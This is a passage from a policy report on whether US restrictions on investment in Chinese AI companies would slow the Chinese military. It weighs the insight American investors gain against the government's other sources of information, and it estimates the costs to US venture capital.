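The army's purchases are better evidence of whom it depends on. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI contracts that the army awarded. State-owned defense companies were the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers they analyzed reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those, about 165 companies, were founded after 2010. An older CSET study found much the same among 273 suppliers, and many of them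 had received state capital.

Some of these companies' products have civilian uses. Defense One (2025) describes PIESAT's contract for a "virtual simulation training system" for drones. The army could use the system to prepare crews for combat, or to assist the supposed research ships that increasingly appear near Taiwan.

An investment ban that slowed young private companies could affect the army, but it is harder to say whether it would delay the army, because contract records don't show what the army would have done if a supplier had been late. It might have waited or bought from a state-owned company. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied thousands of the army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including some for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Systems like these also need sensors, secure networks and the army's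 own data. If those aren't ready, a better AI model won't bring the system into service sooner.

### Models the army can download

DeepSeek is a useful test of the link between American investment and Chinese military use of AI, since it had no American backers and publishes its main models as open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of army procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which an army unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, that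 would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". Such notices show what units wanted but give little evidence of how well the tools work.

No American investment rule could have stopped these units from using DeepSeek, because the army needs neither shares in the lab nor its consent. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers, and an army can do the same. Publishing a model this way also lets Americans study it, but who can use the model then has almost nothing to do with who invests in the lab. The Observatory uses its evidence to argue for limits on computing power, which could delay a model regardless of who funded it.

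An investment ban could still delay the army if it delayed the models that the army downloads. The delay would be limited, because the army could switch to the best American open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the American frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If every Chinese lab had shut down, an army that relied on downloads would have been set back 84 days. Slowing a few Chinese labs would set it back less.

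The figure depends on timing. Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days earlier, and the upper limit on the delay would rise if American companies stopped releasing such models. The army might also refuse to use an American model for sensitive work for fear of hidden flaws, and a general index is only a rough guide to military value. Still, the possible delay for general-purpose language models is weeks or a few months, and the investment rules could cause only part of it.

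### Where the case for restriction is strongest

Supporters of the restrictions have a better argument about small companies than about the famous labs. A downloaded model can't fly a drone until someone connects it to cameras, maps and radios, and small suppliers do much of this work. A start-up that adapts existing models needs few advanced chips, so a lack of money is more likely to be what holds it back. It seldom has a rich founder, and early-stage funding had become much scarcer by 2025. Such a company can also sell directly to the army, so losing an investor could delay a military product without slowing China's most advanced AI. If only two or three companies make the product, the army may have nobody else to buy it from.

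The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that Americans would have invested in these companies. A company that depends on army contracts has little chance of winning foreign customers or listing in New York, so dollar funds have few reasons to buy its shares. The state has good reasons to fund it, as it did for many of the suppliers in the older CSET study. The current rules also already forbid Americans to invest in a company that develops AI exclusively for military use. The wider ban would matter for companies that sell to both civilians and the military, as makers of drone software often do. An investor may not know about a company's army contract, or the company may win it after the deal closes.

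The best reason to restrict investment is probably that American money could help Chinese chip designers. As Chorzempa pointed out, money that helps China replace American chips undermines the export controls. It eases the chip shortage for every Chinese lab, so an extra $50 million could do more for Chinese AI at a chip company than at a lab that can't buy the hardware it wants. But Epoch AI and Qian both trace the shortage to how many chips and how much memory China can obtain, and a design company can't fix that without a factory able to make its product. Chinese chip designers can also raise money elsewhere, as Biren and Iluvatar CoreX did in Hong Kong. The Treasury regulates chip investments separately from AI, so this reasoning supports keeping the chip rules but gives little support to banning investment in nearly every company that develops AI.

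Researchers could test the argument about small suppliers by matching the companies in McFaul and colleagues' contract data with venture funding databases. They could then check whether suppliers backed by dollar funds before 2023 went on to win fewer army contracts than similar suppliers that never had such backing. A large gap would be the first direct sign that losing American investors had slowed the army's purchases. If the two groups did equally well, the army probably lost little.

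## What investors see and how much of it reaches Washington

The case for allowing US investment in Chinese AI depends on American investors learning something useful about it and on officials hearing what they learn. Investors learn things about Chinese companies that outsiders can't, but there is much less evidence that this information reaches officials. Until January 2025, investors had no duty to report individual AI deals to the Treasury.

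### Four kinds of visibility

An American investor in a Chinese AI firm might learn who else is funding it, what it plans to build, how well its products work, whether the Chinese military uses them, and how the industry as a whole is doing. The table shows what an investor in each role would normally see under the contract rights common in venture deals.

| Kind of visibility | Minority shareholder with information rights | Board member | Limited partner |
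|---|---|---|---|
| Who is funding the firm | Every shareholder and stake | The same, and often which investors the firm is courting | The fund's own companies, with an estimated value for each |
| Technical plans and results | The budget, the accounts and what the founders choose to show | Product plans, delays, key hires and chip supply, but seldom code or data | Almost nothing |
| State of the industry | For a venture fund, what it hears from many founders | The managers' view of their rivals | Broad trends across several funds |
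| Military use | Large customers, if the accounts name them | Major contracts, unless the managers hide them | Almost nothing |

Funding is the easiest of these to see. Anyone who buys into a round normally receives a list of every shareholder and the size of each stake, so a single investor could work out how much of that company's funding came from Americans. Commercial databases have to piece this information together from announcements, which is why CSET could not determine the American share of the $40.2 billion in its count.

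How much technical knowledge investors gain is harder to judge. McHenry, the House Republican who defended American seats on Chinese boards, made the boldest claim. In a letter to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, McHenry (2023) wrote that American venture firms typically acquire control, decision-making rights, board seats or "material nonpublic technical information" when they invest, but he gave no examples of such information. A director hears mostly about schedules, budgets and staff, and seldom needs to see how a lab trains its models. But schedules can matter to officials. If a lab's next model is four months late because a shipment of chips never arrived, the board will know why, while someone who tests the lab's released models will see only that no new one has appeared.

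A venture fund learns most of what it knows about the industry from companies it turns down. If its partners meet 300 AI founders a year and invest in six, they hear about chip shortages, salaries and customers from all 300. A fund that can't invest has little reason to ask for these meetings, and founders have little reason to agree to them. Under a ban, Americans therefore also lose some knowledge of companies in which no American owned shares. This may be the largest loss of insight, but the Treasury's reporting form doesn't cover this kind of knowledge.

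Washington cares most about military use, which investors are least likely to see. A company that sells to the army has good reason to keep the details from an American on its board. The current rules give it another reason, because a military purpose can make the investment illegal. Investors must ask about military use before they buy, and a founder who wants the money has a motive to deny it.

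### What investors may pass on

The confidentiality agreements that investors and directors sign commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. An American director can probably name a customer on a compulsory Treasury form without breaking a contract, but may be breaking one by mentioning the same customer informally to a US official. A reporting rule can therefore give the government information that would otherwise stay private, but only what the form requires.

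Chinese law is a bigger obstacle for people who live in China. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids people and organizations there to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. McHenry mentioned in his letter to Yellen that Beijing was already cracking down on Western firms and business intelligence services. The partners who know a Chinese company best often live near it, so they take the greatest risk by talking. This helps explain why some venture firms hesitated to give even a congressional committee basic information about their funds.

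Commenters told the U.S. Treasury Department that Chinese restrictions could stop investors from collecting the information they needed. The department still expects a diligent inquiry, but it allows filers who cannot answer a question to explain why and describe how they tried to find out.

Investors can also talk to officials voluntarily. The CIA has long interviewed American businesspeople about what they see abroad. Whatever it has learned from investors in Chinese AI is secret, so the public record may understate how much reaches the government. But if Chinese founders came to believe that American directors briefed Washington, they would tell those directors less or keep them off the board. DeepSeek's first outside funding round showed that a sought-after lab can raise billions of dollars while giving most of its investors no vote.

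### What a notification must contain

Notifications are the only way investors regularly have to send the government information about Chinese AI companies. A filing covers the price, the investor's stake, the Chinese company's managers and ownership, and what the investor knows about its customers. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Content of notifications*, the relevant section of the current rules, investors must also give the commercial reason for the deal, explain why they think the rules cover it, and say how they worked out the price. They must describe their own ownership, disclose any agreement or option to invest more, and identify the listed technology that the company works on. For chip companies, they must name the generation of manufacturing technology behind the products.

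Most of these items are about ownership. The form gives officials a good account of who is funding a company, along with names that intelligence analysts can look up elsewhere. It gives them only what the investor happens to know about military use. It doesn't require test results, research plans or any information about rival companies.

In a 2023 notice asking for comments on its planned rules, the U.S. Treasury proposed a form that would collect details of the Chinese company's research, business plans and relationships with the Chinese government, along with the deal documents and a description of the investor's own background checks. The final form leaves out research and business plans, and investors keep the documents unless the Treasury asks for them.

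The Treasury can share a filing with Congress and, where it matters for national security, with other American agencies and allied governments. It may also question the investor. Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) quotes a lawyer who confirmed that officials were sending comments and questions about filings. Under the rules, however, a filer may hear nothing after an electronic receipt.

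Most of what the form collects is out of date within months. Suppose a California fund buys 8% of a Shanghai robot maker in March and gets an observer's seat on the board. By the end of April the Treasury has the ownership chart and a description of the known customers. In November the observer learns that the Chinese army has ordered 200 robots. The fund must correct errors in its filing and supply any answers it couldn't give at first, but the rules don't appear to require reports of later events. The Treasury might hear about the order only if an official happened to ask the fund.

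### About 100 filings and one fine

The U.S. Treasury received roughly 100 notifications from venture firms, banks and other investors in 21 months, or about 57 a year. They show that Americans went on investing in Chinese chips and AI after the rules took effect. This figure can't be compared directly with CSET's count of 401 Chinese AI deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, which also averages 57 a year, because the notifications include chip deals and leave out AI deals that the rules ban or don't cover. The notifications also can't give officials a view of the whole industry, in which CSET counted more than 300 deals a year by investors of all nationalities.

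The Treasury's figure doesn't separate AI from chips, and the filings are confidential, so people outside the government can't tell whether officials learned anything new from them. The 2023 notice said the Treasury would evaluate the program within a year of its start, and a published evaluation could show whether they did.

The program's first penalty was $200,000 for an unreported investment of $92,478. It went to Amidi LLC, the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young technology companies. In April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi owned bought a stake in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company. The rules apparently allowed the deal if it was reported. According to Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026), the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, and Amidi probably had to report it because Noematrix develops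 AI to control robots.

Officials can sometimes find out who funds whom without notifications, which weakens the case for valuing notifications mainly as a record of those deals. They discovered a Chinese subsidiary's investment of less than $100,000 in Noematrix even though no one had filed a notification. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that they can draw on public information, tips and other agencies, and can issue subpoenas. But monitoring may reveal a deal without revealing what Amidi's fund knew about Noematrix's customers, which is a question on the notification form. One discovery also doesn't show how many other unreported deals officials have missed.

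### What a ban would end

If the proposed ban replaced reporting for new AI deals, officials would lose the ownership charts, managers' names and customer descriptions for those deals, and could no longer question the investors or ask for their pitch decks. The share of notifications that involve AI is not public, but if it were 40 of the first 100, the Treasury would receive about 23 fewer filings a year.

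The Treasury would still get some information from investors who discovered too late that a company develops AI and from those who asked it about a planned deal. Reports on chip deals would become more useful. Dechert says notifications would have to include information that the Treasury now typically gets through follow-up questions.

The Treasury made a good argument in 2024 for requiring reports on AI deals. Commenters had asked it to exempt medical robots and vehicles from the reporting rule for AI that controls robots, and it refused because an exemption "would reduce the U.S. Government’s visibility" into deals involving technology with both civilian and military uses. A prohibition reduces that visibility too. Officials don't need to track American money and advice that a ban has stopped, but the Chinese company will go on building robots with someone else's money, and officials will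 still want to know who buys them.

Two other ideas in the proposal might make up for part of the loss. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) describes a way for the public to submit confidential evidence that a company works on a listed technology, and a possible public database of covered companies.

The Treasury already has a tips line for violations, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty For Violation Of The Outbound Investment Security* (2026). The new channel would instead collect evidence about Chinese companies. A rival, a former employee or an investor who had turned down a deal could report, for example, that a start-up in Hangzhou was writing drone software. This could alert officials to companies they had never heard of. But people send tips only when they have a reason to, and a rival may just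 want to cause trouble. Officials would also learn little about how good a company's software is, because the evidence would be about whether the company meets a legal definition. Fewer Americans will also have information to submit as American investors leave Chinese AI.

A database of covered companies would mostly send information from the government to investors. National Law Review's *An Outbound Hole in Your Compliance Manual Can Be Costly* (2026) notes that the government publishes no such list, so investors must check each company themselves. The Treasury rejected a list in 2024 because it would change often and probably leave companies out. A database would save investors legal work, and people might write in to correct mistakes. It would also show Beijing which companies Washington had noticed.

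### Who argues that investment brings insight

McHenry was comparing American investors in China with Chinese investors in the United States before the executive order. McHenry (2022) wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and asked anyone who thought the logic of screening foreign investors was "stood on its head" when Americans invested in China to offer a consistent theory. In the 2023 letter to Yellen, he called it "inexplicable" that the administration hoped to rescue China from the risks that foreign investors bring.

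In November 2023, McHenry and six other House Republicans opposed a Senate provision that would have required investors to notify the government of certain outbound deals but would not have banned any. In a letter, they asked why the United States would stop Americans from going abroad "to pry open the world's most opaque major economy". Burack (2024) quotes the letter to rebut it in *The Truth About Investment in China*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. He complained that politicians who said Washington lacked data were blocking the effort to collect it.

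That criticism is fair, because investors' knowledge can't inform policy if it never reaches officials. McHenry answered in 2022 that the administration should map the problem before designing a solution. Their position is also consistent if the benefit they had in mind was American influence over Chinese companies, or knowledge that American companies use themselves, since neither depends on a report to the government.

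Supporters of reporting wanted the government to see where American money was going. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Maxine Waters Wants Screening of Silicon Valley Investments in China* quotes a witness from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, on "shedding a light on the dark pools of money" that flow into risky deals. Waters, the senior Democrat on McHenry's committee, suggested talking to venture firms to see how far they would cooperate.

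In reply to McHenry's argument, American Compass, a conservative research group, said that Americans invest in China as private individuals and firms. It said they use the control, data and technology they gain there for their own profit, generally without considering the nation's interests. Burack added that Beijing will never let foreigners exercise meaningful control over its technology companies.

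No one in these exchanges estimated how much insight investment brings. McHenry asked Yellen to say, "to within five years", how long the planned order would delay China, but he gave no figure for how much insight the United States would lose. The Treasury's 2023 notice asked the public to name areas of AI where American investment might give the United States a strategic benefit, and to provide data if possible. No published study has measured what American officials learned from investors in Chinese AI, or what they would lose under a ban.

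### Do shareholders carry knowledge home?

The nearest research looks at investment in the opposite direction, from foreign companies into American start-ups. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which foreign money lets an American start-up pursue a technology it couldn't otherwise afford, but some of the knowledge spills over to the investor and its home country. In the model, the American government may do best by making such investment more expensive, even though the investment helps American start-ups. The paper's data on foreign corporate investments contain evidence consistent with such spillovers.

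Beijing faces the same choice over American stakes in Chinese start-ups. If the model applies there too, Beijing may want fewer American investors than the start-ups do, and a US ban would spare it some of the leakage, which is McHenry's point in economic terms.

But the study is weaker evidence about American venture funds in China, because the investors it covers are companies that can use what they learn in their own products. In another article, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) explain that this is why US concern has centered on foreign corporations. The closest American counterparts to these investors are corporate investors such as Qualcomm Ventures and Intel Capital. An ordinary venture fund has no laboratory, but it can tell the American companies it backs what Chinese competitors are doing, as far as its contracts allow.

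What an American company learns may also never reach the government. If a chip maker learned from a Chinese start-up which features AI developers wanted, it might sell a better chip. The United States would benefit, but this wouldn't help the Treasury or the Pentagon judge Chinese AI. Chinese companies may also be able to withhold more from their investors than American companies can, because employees who share information risk prosecution under China's data and espionage laws.

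There is little research on how cross-border investment affects technology transfer. In VoxEU's *Cross-border venture capital, technology flows, and national security*, Akcigit and colleagues wrote that the question had received almost no attention.

Beijing's investigation of DiDi and its 2026 instruction on American capital are slight evidence that foreign owners learn valuable things, because Beijing would have less reason to restrict American owners who learned nothing that mattered. But the reported motive in 2026 was control, which a government can worry about even if it has no secrets to protect.

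### What Washington knew when investment was open

For years Americans could invest in Chinese AI almost freely, yet officials and experts complained that they knew very little about it. In a 2024 statement to a congressional commission, Bauerle Danzman wrote that "we simply do not know the full universe of U.S. investments into China", because investors did not have to report them. She added that the government knows much more about the capabilities of American businesses than about those of Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had to open an investigation to learn what five venture firms had been doing in Chinese AI and chips.

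Official statistics were little help. Scissors (2024) testified to the same commission that American money often passes through offshore financial centers, which hide where it ends up. The public figures for direct investment also use categories too broad to identify individual AI start-ups. Through 2022, the largest category for mainland China was wholesale trade, at nearly $19 billion, followed by computers and electronic products, at just over $17 billion. In Hong Kong, more than half of the total was in holding companies.

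McHenry said in September 2023 that he had asked Yellen for data to justify restrictions, and that "there is no data to begin with". He was arguing against the executive order, but his remark also weakens his claim that open investment would give Americans insight into China, because open investment had produced no data that Yellen could send him.

These complaints were mostly about who was funding whom. Investors may still have known a lot, and intelligence agencies may have learned about a company's technical plans from an American director. But officials who couldn't identify the investors would have had trouble finding the right people to ask. Since January 2025, officials have received investors' names through notifications for some AI deals.

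The notifications also miss many older stakes. In its 2023 notice, the Treasury said it might ask for information about deals made after the August 2023 executive order. American investment in Chinese AI had peaked by then, and investors who bought in before the order and have not added to their stakes have never had to file a notification.

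## Other ways the United States learns about Chinese AI

Americans can learn about Chinese AI without investing in it by testing Chinese models, reading papers and government notices, and studying satellite images of data centers. The case for openness depends on investors adding to what Washington knows, which they do only if they learn something these sources miss, or learn it sooner.

### Testing the models

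American testers who download a Chinese model can study it for as long as they like without the lab seeing the tasks they give it. A director of the lab might hear the model's scores before its release, but after the release the testers probably know more about its abilities than the director does.

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One exercise used 41 known flaws in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model a month earlier, scored 24%. The most capable models ran their own commands on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, but Kimi K3 never did. In another exercise the models attacked a simulated company network that had no defenders, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with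 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot was preparing to publish Kimi K3's weights at the time, and the testers ran only some of their usual hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is therefore based only on the browser exercise and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Testers can learn a lot about a model without its weights, but less than they could with them, and they have to send their private test questions to someone else's computers.

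Tests cover only the models a lab has released. They don't show what the lab will build next, how many chips it has, or whether the Chinese army uses a modified version of its models.

### Papers, documents and notices

Chinese labs publish technical papers with many of their models. DeepSeek acknowledged in its V4 paper that the model trailed the best ones by about 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months from its own tests, so the paper was fairly candid but somewhat understated the lag.

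Outsiders can also work out things that a company didn't state directly. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, did this for LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Meituan said it had trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation then gives the training compute:

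6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

The current rules ban private investment in developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the estimate is too rough to show whether LongCat exceeded that threshold. Cunningham also narrowed down which chips Meituan used. Meituan had mentioned that each had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which ruled out Huawei's newer chips and pointed to its older 910B or something similar.

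The method depends on what companies choose to publish. Meituan did not say how long the training took, how efficiently the chips ran or how often they failed. A director could have asked about all three. Moonshot did not disclose how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as Meituan used for LongCat.

Chinese-language material has long been an underused source. Arnold told Congress's US-China commission in 2021 that Beijing invested heavily in monitoring foreign science and technology and that the United States had made no similar effort. He added that the little Beijing reveals about military technology tends to appear in Chinese and often goes untranslated. Translation is now much less of an obstacle, though someone still has to know which of the many available documents are worth reading. In July 2026 the newsletter Sinocism (2026) published an English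 version of a DeepSeek investor meeting that Anthropic's Claude had translated and an editor had checked.

Procurement notices, such as the Chinese army's requests for tools built on DeepSeek's models, are the most useful of these documents for learning about military use, though they leave out secret purchases. An investor in the supplier might also hear whether the army renewed its contract, but only if the founder mentioned it.

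### Chips and data centers

Satellite images show much of what China is building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and a model of how much cooling the chips need. Epoch AI judged that a building was operating when the images showed colored blurs on its cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and also noted cars parked outside. According to a local government notice, another building passed its completion check around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in late December, allowing three months to install servers.

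As of August, Epoch AI estimated that the site could do as much computing as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The forecast of 141,000 for early 2028 is less certain. For the newest building, Epoch AI took a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and scaled it down to about 76%, the share of server racks in use across the district.

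An image of a building doesn't show who rents the computers inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents that are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". A ByteDance director would know whether the company owns and uses them. Public data is also incomplete. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built a worldwide dataset of 500 systems from public sources and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of total capacity.

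Smuggled chips are harder still to count. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by all routes through 2025, a range wide enough that officials could use better information. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls for a "know your customer" scheme, which would require sellers to check who is buying. Washington would probably learn more from that than from investors, because the scheme would cover every customer of the sellers it applied to.

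Journalists sometimes learn of plans before there is anything to photograph, including details that satellite images would not show, such as how many chips a company will install and what it will use them for. In September 2026 TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and to use them to answer users' queries rather than to train models. The sources were anonymous, and the plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

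### American users and official talks

American companies learn about Chinese models by using them. Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in both countries mention Chinese models in their papers, but that American patents hardly ever do. They suspect that companies leave the models out of patents out of legal caution, so American businesses probably know more about Chinese AI than the public record shows. A company that has adapted a Chinese model to its own work for a year may understand its faults better than a government tester who has only a few weeks with it. But the company has no general duty to tell the government what it finds, and it learns nothing about the lab's plans.

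Official contacts are new and narrow. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. A working channel could alert Washington to an accident at a Chinese lab that no investor had heard about. Apart from such reports, American officials will hear what Beijing wants them to hear, and even that may be unclear. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

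### DeepSeek before January 2025

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is a good test of these sources because it surprised so many people. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. OpenAI had told the National Security Council and others that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025).

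Much of DeepSeek's story was public before the company alarmed investors in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his first public interview in May 2023, when his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was moving into large models. 暗涌Waves published it in Chinese as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). A year later DeepSeek released V2 at about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut their prices in response. On 27 November 2024 ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated a second interview into English and called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". By then DeepSeek had also released a preview of R1. In December it published V3 with a technical report that estimated the computing cost of training at $5.6 million, about a tenth of what Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, estimated for comparable American models. That low cost was much of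 what alarmed investors the next month.

These signs are easy to overrate in hindsight. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, cites glowing profiles in the Chinese press, a large new office, and the computing subsidies that the city of Hangzhou offers AI developers. Many start-ups that later failed could have had the same. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek was rarely mentioned even in China's AI community before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the price war, but people who had noticed a cheap model may not have expected a leading one. Analysts had a fair chance of spotting DeepSeek between May and November 2024, and little excuse for missing it from late December.

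Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, told Congress that the government lacked people able to interpret what DeepSeek had published. The government's first reaction therefore relied on the company's own account of its models. He proposed a technical team, possibly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that could test foreign models and predict the abilities of unreleased ones. CAISI, part of NIST, now tests foreign models.

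DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026, so no outside investor could have warned anyone. If an American fund had held a board seat in 2024, its director would have known roughly when R1 was due and how many chips DeepSeek had. The chip count would have been useful to the officials who enforce export controls, since outsiders were very unsure of it. The company acknowledged 10,000 Nvidia A100s, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 of a newer and faster type.

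The director's knowledge would then have had to reach an analyst. According to the Cipher Brief article, American intelligence officers face "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they can contact people in US industry, because their agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. The government did not act on a published report, so it might well have missed a director's remark too.

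### What DeepSeek's investors heard in 2026

In July 2026 someone leaked a transcript of a roughly four-hour meeting in which Liang answered questions from investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). If it is genuine, it offers a rare chance to compare what a Chinese lab tells its investors with what outsiders already know.

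ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* summarizes the meeting. Liang said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. He said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He expected revenue from business customers this year in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He admitted that his team didn't yet know how to build a model that keeps learning, which he considers the most important problem in AI.

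Information like the remark about noncompliant chips could justify McHenry's faith in American shareholders. Estimates based on trade statistics can suggest that chips are reaching China illegally, but this founder apparently admitted that his own company could get them. An official who heard this in time would know which company to investigate.

Other parts of the transcript were less reliable than they sounded. Liang reportedly treated four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham checked this ratio against public specifications and found it reasonable for answering users' questions, but estimated that training a leading model would take eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia one. A fund manager who passed Liang's figure to Washington without that qualification would have overstated DeepSeek's ability to train models on Chinese hardware.

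DeepSeek's main outside investors were Chinese, so Americans learned what Liang had told the investors only because it leaked. DeepSeek then suspended a second funding round meant to raise at least 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), partly because Liang was reportedly frustrated by the leak. Founders who saw this will probably tell their investors less, whatever the investors' nationality.

### If the open sources close

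Some open sources may be providing less information. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights. In 2024 the company had published more than 100 open-weight models from one earlier family. In July 2026 Beijing discussed limiting overseas access to Chinese models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their supercomputers, possibly because of American export controls, though they found that this had not reduced their data's coverage.

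Chinese developers have also continued to publish models since Beijing's discussion. DeepSeek published the weights of a new version of V4 Flash at the end of July, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so no general ban on publishing had taken effect by then. Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Jin and colleagues argue that export controls gave Chinese developers more reason to share models, since anyone can run and improve an open model without depending on foreign suppliers. Alibaba may simply have decided that it could earn more from a closed model.

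If open sources closed, investors' knowledge would become more valuable. The Kimi K3 assessment gives some idea of how much testers lose when they can't run a model themselves. If a lab also stopped selling access abroad, testers might have no way to evaluate its models, and a director who saw the internal scores would be one of the few remaining sources.

But Beijing would probably close the investment channel at the same time. A government that kept a model from foreigners for security reasons would have little reason to let an American sit on its developer's board. In April 2026, Beijing had already told several leading labs to refuse American money without its approval. A Chinese report reposted by ChainCatcher attributes one well-known investor's absence from the DeepSeek round to its fund's Middle Eastern backers. This is a rumor from a weak source, but it would fit with Beijing's restrictions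 on foreign money.

The two channels could still close at different times. A private lab might keep its weights secret for commercial reasons but want foreign investors, and Beijing might approve the investment. An American director would then be more useful than before. Alibaba does not fit this case because it is a listed company, and buyers of its shares get no private information. The largest private labs are a poor fit too, because current rules already forbid Americans to buy into a lab whose models exceed the computing threshold.

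The sources in this section work best for large labs, which publish models and papers and fill data centers big enough to see from space. A start-up of 30 people that builds an AI agent for factories may do none of these things. Neither Beijing's reported instruction nor the current ban covers most companies of that size, but the proposed rules would. American investors are most likely to know something that nobody else in the United States does about companies like these, although officials have less reason to care about any one of them. If the start-up sells abroad, Americans can also buy and test its product, but they won't learn from it who the other customers are.

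## Costs to American venture capital and technology companies

Under the restrictions, American investors may earn lower returns, pay for legal checks, split up firms that worked in both countries, and lose deals to foreign investors who face no such rules. The Treasury has estimated only the cost of the legal checks, which is the easiest of these costs to measure and probably the smallest.

### Returns forgone

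Investors who can't buy into a Chinese AI firm can put the money somewhere else, so they lose less than the profit on the forbidden deal. In its July 2024 draft of the current rules, the U.S. Treasury defined the loss as the difference between the return on the forbidden deal and the return on the alternative. If $1 billion would have grown to $3 billion in Chinese AI but grows to $2.5 billion in American AI instead, the rules cost investors $500 million. If the American investment does better, the rules leave investors better off. The Treasury gave no estimate of the loss because it thought any figure would be speculative.

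American investors have plenty of alternatives at home. Chinese AI firms raised only about 7% as much venture capital as American ones in 2025. Americans would have put at most roughly $3.3 billion a year into Chinese AI, which is less than 2% of what American AI firms raised that year.

But most of a venture fund's profit comes from one or two companies, so the average return matters less than the chance of missing one of them. An early-stage fund looks for companies that could return 100 times its investment and expects many of the others to go to zero. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, guessed that Benchmark supplied about $60 million of Manus's rumored $75 million round. At a valuation of $500 million, that would have bought 12% of the company if the valuation included the new money and 10.4% if it didn't. Benchmark would have put about a seventh of a $425 million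 fund into one Chinese-founded start-up.

Meta agreed to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. At that price, a 12% stake would have been worth at least $240 million, or four times the guessed investment. That would have been a good return within a year, though far short of 100 times. Beijing then ordered the parties to undo the sale.

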